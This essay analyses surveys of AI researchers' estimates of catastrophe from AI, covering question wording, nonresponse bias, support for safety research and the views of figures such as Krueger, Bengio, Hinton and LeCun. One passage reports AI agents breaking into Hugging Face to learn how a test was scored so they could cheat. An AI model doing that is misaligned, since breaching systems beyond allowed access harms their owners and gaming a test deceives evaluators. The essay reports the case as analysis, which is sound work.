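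In 2023 AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of the newer question. The median answer was 5% for the general version, about future AI advances causing the outcome, and 10% for a version about people's inability to control future AI systems causing it. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because losing control of advanced AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause the outcome. Different people answered the two versions, so nobody contradicted themselves. But mentioning a specific cause apparently doubled the typical answer, and the rise between 2023 and 2024 was no larger than this effect.

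The rise also looks smaller when measured by the mean. On the general question, the median went from 5% to 10%, while the mean went only from 16.2% to 18.3%. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a few changed answers can move the median a long way. Suppose five researchers answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 50%. If the one who said 5% changes her answer to 10%, the median doubles, but the mean rises only from 13.6% to 14.6%.

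Even the higher mean could be partly due to chance. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that the middle 90% of the 2023 answers ranged from 0% to 70%, with a standard deviation of 23 points. If the 2024 answers varied as much, and about half of the respondents again saw the general version, the difference between the two means has a margin of error of about two points either way, so the true rise could be close to zero or as much as four points.

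Views about timing changed much more. Between 2022 and 2023, as ChatGPT came out, the expected date for human-level AI moved 12 years closer, while the median chance of a catastrophe did not change. Part of the 12-year shift may come from the four added outlets. The dates also depend heavily on the question asked. Researchers in the latest survey gave a 50% chance that all occupations would be automated by 2098, 56 years after the date they gave for machines doing every task better and more cheaply. AI Impacts has not found a clear reason for the gap.

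### Who answered and who did not

Most of the people AI Impacts contacted for its 2023 survey never replied. When *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (Grace, 2024) summarised the results, one reader objected that researchers who don't worry about AI, and who would have answered differently, may not have opened the survey.

The objection could matter a great deal in principle. Suppose 55% of respondents put the chance of a catastrophe at 5% or more, but researchers with that view were twice as likely to respond as the others. Then only about 38% of all invited researchers would hold it, and their median estimate would be below 5%.

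AI Impacts offers several reasons to doubt that the bias was so large. Its invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. It paid people to take part, usually $50, which should attract some who had no interest in the subject. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few could have quit because it asked about extinction. Respondents who said they had thought only a little or very little about the social effects of machines smarter than people also gave a median of 5%, so heavy participation by committed safety researchers cannot explain the result.

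Some of these respondents could not remember ever having thought about the matter, so the 5% figure partly reflects quick guesses. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues, people first read examples of very unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then gave the risk of extinction as one in some number. Their answers were nearly a million times lower than those of people who gave percentages. AI Impacts replies that researchers have observed this effect only once, and that survey respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave numbers similar to or somewhat higher than those of other respondents. The surveys are good evidence that worry about catastrophe is common among AI researchers, but they don't reliably measure how likely a catastrophe is.

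### More support for safety research

In the surveys, researchers also rated how much priority safety research should have compared with today, from "much less" to "much more". *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports that 47% wanted it to have more in 2016, and that 68% did in a separate survey Baobao Zhang and colleagues ran in 2019. PYMNTS's *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047* gives more than 70% for AI Impacts' 2023 survey, and Portfolio gives 72% for 2024.

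If the two series are comparable, most of the increase came before GPT-3, when few people outside a handful of laboratories had any practical use for alignment methods. But they may not be comparable, because Zhang and colleagues described safety broadly, as work that makes AI systems more robust, more trustworthy and more likely to do what their operators intend, and few researchers would want less of that. Their respondents were also less worried about catastrophe than AI Impacts' respondents. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* reports that Zhang's respondents gave a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, on a similar but not identical question.

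Support for AI safety research was widespread years before many people worked on it. In 2019, about two thirds of researchers said safety deserved more priority, but well under 1% of the papers at the three main conferences were about safety, narrowly defined.

Support for safety research also doesn't imply support for slowing AI development. In the 2024 survey, 34% said they would be most optimistic about the next five years if AI developed faster, 29% preferred the current speed and 34% preferred a slower one. The share who wanted it much slower rose from 5% to 9%.

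### Extinction compared with other worries

Estimates of the probability of a disaster do not show how much people think about it. O'Donovan and colleagues surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and, according to Portfolio, asked in an open question what concerned them most. Only 3% named existential risk. The survey had a response rate of 4%, and AI Impacts criticises it for excluding about a fifth of the completed answers. Its result is compatible with such estimates, because a researcher who puts a 10% chance on human disempowerment at some point may still worry more about fake videos in the next election.

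The researchers AI Impacts surveyed ranked their worries in much the same way. Asked about the next 30 years, 83% had substantial or extreme concern about AI making it easier to spread false information, and 77% about large-scale manipulation of public opinion. Around 70% were as concerned about dangerous groups getting powerful tools such as engineered viruses. These forms of misuse worried more respondents than a powerful AI system with badly chosen goals, the danger that started the field of alignment, which 46% rated as a substantial or extreme concern.

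Specialists in AI risk don't agree on a main danger either. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 international experts to choose the three areas, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, which 27% of the experts chose, followed by concentration of power at 24%. If the experts had chosen at random, each area would have received 12.5%, so even the top choice was only about twice as common as it would have been by chance.

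Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report, describes a smaller poll from October 2026 in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to AI papers. About 30% found it very plausible that a system able to improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible. Nearly 40% wanted the most advanced systems to be developed more slowly. Yet 49% expected AI's long-term effect to be fairly or very good, while 29% expected it to be somewhat or extremely bad. With 103 respondents, each percentage could be off by almost ten points even if Cybernews had picked the respondents at random.

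### What David Krueger remembers

Krueger, who worked on AI safety throughout the period, recalls that when he brought it up around 2013, most AI researchers did not want to hear about extinction. The deep learning researchers he knew dismissed even Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the field's main textbook, as a representative of an older kind of AI.

By about 2016 the hostility had mostly turned into politeness. When strangers at conferences asked Krueger what he worked on, he would answer that he was trying to stop AI from taking over the world and killing everyone. They would say that was cool and start describing their own work on computer vision. When he asked whether they were worried, they said not really. He felt they were humouring him as they would a member of a cult.

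Then language models made alignment useful. From 2020 on, students told Krueger half a dozen times at every AI conference he attended that they wanted to work on alignment but their professors called it a waste of time. He had heard the same complaint about deep learning some years earlier. Within a few years the professors changed their minds too, and the usual attitude became that there was obviously an alignment problem, but that it was not an existential risk.

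Krueger thinks AI researchers took up the subject because of "the practical utility of alignment methods for large language models", not because they feared extinction. He had expected scientists to take it up out of curiosity, since it raises the kind of basic questions they usually enjoy, but he says few did. The new interest made him uneasy because the methods people were adopting did little to show whether a system could be trusted.

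He describes a second change in 2021 and 2022, when professors who had been in the field at least as long as he had began to tell him that they were seriously worried about human extinction and to ask what they should do. They often hinted at the subject to see how he would react before they said what they thought.

The surveys fit the first part of this account fairly well. If fear of catastrophe had drawn researchers to alignment, the median estimate should have risen as the work spread, but it was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The earlier rise in support for safety research fits less well, though Krueger's claim is about what researchers choose to work on, and they can support safety research without doing it themselves.

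Krueger's memory of growing alarm in 2022 is harder to match with the surveys, because that year's median probability for an extremely bad outcome was the same as in 2016. Both can be true, since the median would not have changed if everyone who used to say 10% had started to say 40%. Krueger also met an unusual selection of people, because worried professors had more reason than unworried ones to seek out a colleague known for working on extinction risk. He is also an advocate who initiated the 2023 statement on extinction and now runs Evitable, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from AI. His memories may still be accurate, but they can't show what share of the field had changed its views.

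### Bengio, Hinton and people inside the companies

Yoshua Bengio is one of a few well-known researchers whose change of mind is on record. Krueger recalls that Bengio first thought fear of AI takeover was nonsense. Bengio soon came to consider it a valid but not urgent concern that a few people should study. In March 2026 he told Canada's House of Commons that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", according to IBTimes' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. He says his view changed because progress came much faster than he expected. He had thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away and now thinks it may be only years away. He is particularly worried about systems that act instead of just answering questions.

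Geoffrey Hinton, who had also played down the danger at first, told the BBC in September 2026 that 10% did not seem an unreasonable estimate of the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade. He added that nobody knows how to estimate this, so the number is best read as his judgment that the danger is too large to ignore. His main reason for concern is that people have never created anything that might soon be smarter than they are.

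Paul Christiano mostly changed his view of how soon AI could become dangerous. He had worked on AI safety for a decade when Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, quoted him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

Christiano was responding to the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic. Coxon wrote that AI developers sincerely think their work could wipe out humanity before the decade ends. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance of extinction within the next decade above 10%, according to the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

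It is unclear whether most of their colleagues agree. AI Impacts finds its survey participants through published papers. The leading companies publish less than they used to, so AI Impacts thinks their researchers are probably under-represented. The sample also excludes engineers who build products with AI but have never written a paper.

SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* (2026), a Czech report, describes videos in which the non-profit Palisade Research interviewed 12 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Geoffrey Irving put the chance of human extinction at about 50%. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said it was at least 10%, which he called absurdly high. He said he would leave if he did not believe his work reduced the risk. Mary Phuong, also of Google DeepMind, told viewers to be suspicious of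 her because a laboratory pays her.

Palisade found its interviewees through its own contacts, and it admits that people with something to say were the most likely to accept and that safety teams are over-represented. The interviews show that some people with inside knowledge hold very high estimates and keep working at the companies, but they can't show what other employees think.

### Researchers who remain unconvinced

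Many researchers still consider the danger remote. In 2024, 49% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment below 10%, and in 2023 at least 5% put it at zero. Kauk notes that estimates from "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate forecasting, have been about a tenth of those from specialists.

Yann LeCun is the best-known sceptic among the founders of deep learning. He has argued for years that the wish to dominate others comes from human evolution, not intelligence, so a clever machine need not have it. He also expects engineers to choose future systems' objectives and build in limits, much as they have made other powerful machines safe.

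The older argument about AI risk holds that resources and freedom from interference help with almost any goal, so it does not depend on an AI wanting to dominate. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 are a modest example. According to SMARTmania, they did so mainly to find out how a test was being scored, so that they could cheat. LeCun's second point is therefore the more important one, because if engineers can reliably give a system the objective they intend, he has an answer to this case too. But giving a system the intended objective is the alignment problem, and nobody has yet shown that it is solved for today's models. LeCun could still be right that it will turn out to be ordinary engineering.

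Other doubts are about how close such systems are. In 2016, AI Impacts asked researchers about the argument that AI would improve itself explosively soon after reaching human level. Half thought the argument unlikely to be broadly correct, and 29% thought it likely. In the Cybernews poll ten years later, 52% of researchers said that AI would need a fundamental breakthrough to match a well-educated person across many kinds of intellectual work, though 22% thought such AI already existed. Someone who thinks a breakthrough is needed can reasonably put off worrying, as Andrew Ng did in his remark about overpopulation on Mars. That reason is weaker now than when he made the remark, because researchers' forecasts have moved from 45 years away in 2016 to 18 in 2024, and breakthroughs come with little warning.

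Krueger identifies a newer objection, that AI is all hype and the talk of extinction is a corporate scam. He replies that people were worrying about extinction before any of today's leading AI companies existed. This is a good answer to the claim that the companies invented the worry, but it doesn't settle whether they exaggerate it now.

### Changed minds or new people

The average opinion in a field can change without anyone changing their mind. Suppose 30% of established researchers and 55% of newcomers see at least a 10% chance of catastrophe, and nobody reconsiders. As newcomers grow from a fifth of the field to four fifths, the overall share rises from 35% to 50%.

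AI Impacts draws a new pool of authors for each survey instead of following the same people, so its results can't show how much of the long-term rise in support for safety research came from people who had once been indifferent. This matters because AI research has grown quickly. The three main conferences accepted more than three times as many papers in 2024 as in 2019, and many of the authors must have been students or working in other fields when AI Impacts ran its first survey.

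Turnover is a less likely explanation for changes over short periods. The 2023 and 2024 surveys were 14 months apart and drew on the same six outlets, and many researchers publish every year. Between the two surveys, the expected date for human-level AI moved five years closer. Newcomers alone could have caused this shift only if their expectations were very different from everyone else's, so it is more likely that many people revised their forecasts as they watched the models improve.

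The evidence that researchers changed their minds about the danger itself comes mostly from individuals. Bengio and Hinton had worked on neural networks for decades, and so had some of the professors who came to Krueger in 2022. But journalists and campaigners have good reason to seek out people who became more worried, and a researcher who quietly became less worried would rarely make the news. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) found that between 38% and 51% of respondents in 2023, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. In 2024, with the three versions of the newer question combined, the share was 51%. These figures show little sign of a large shift among ordinary researchers between the two years.
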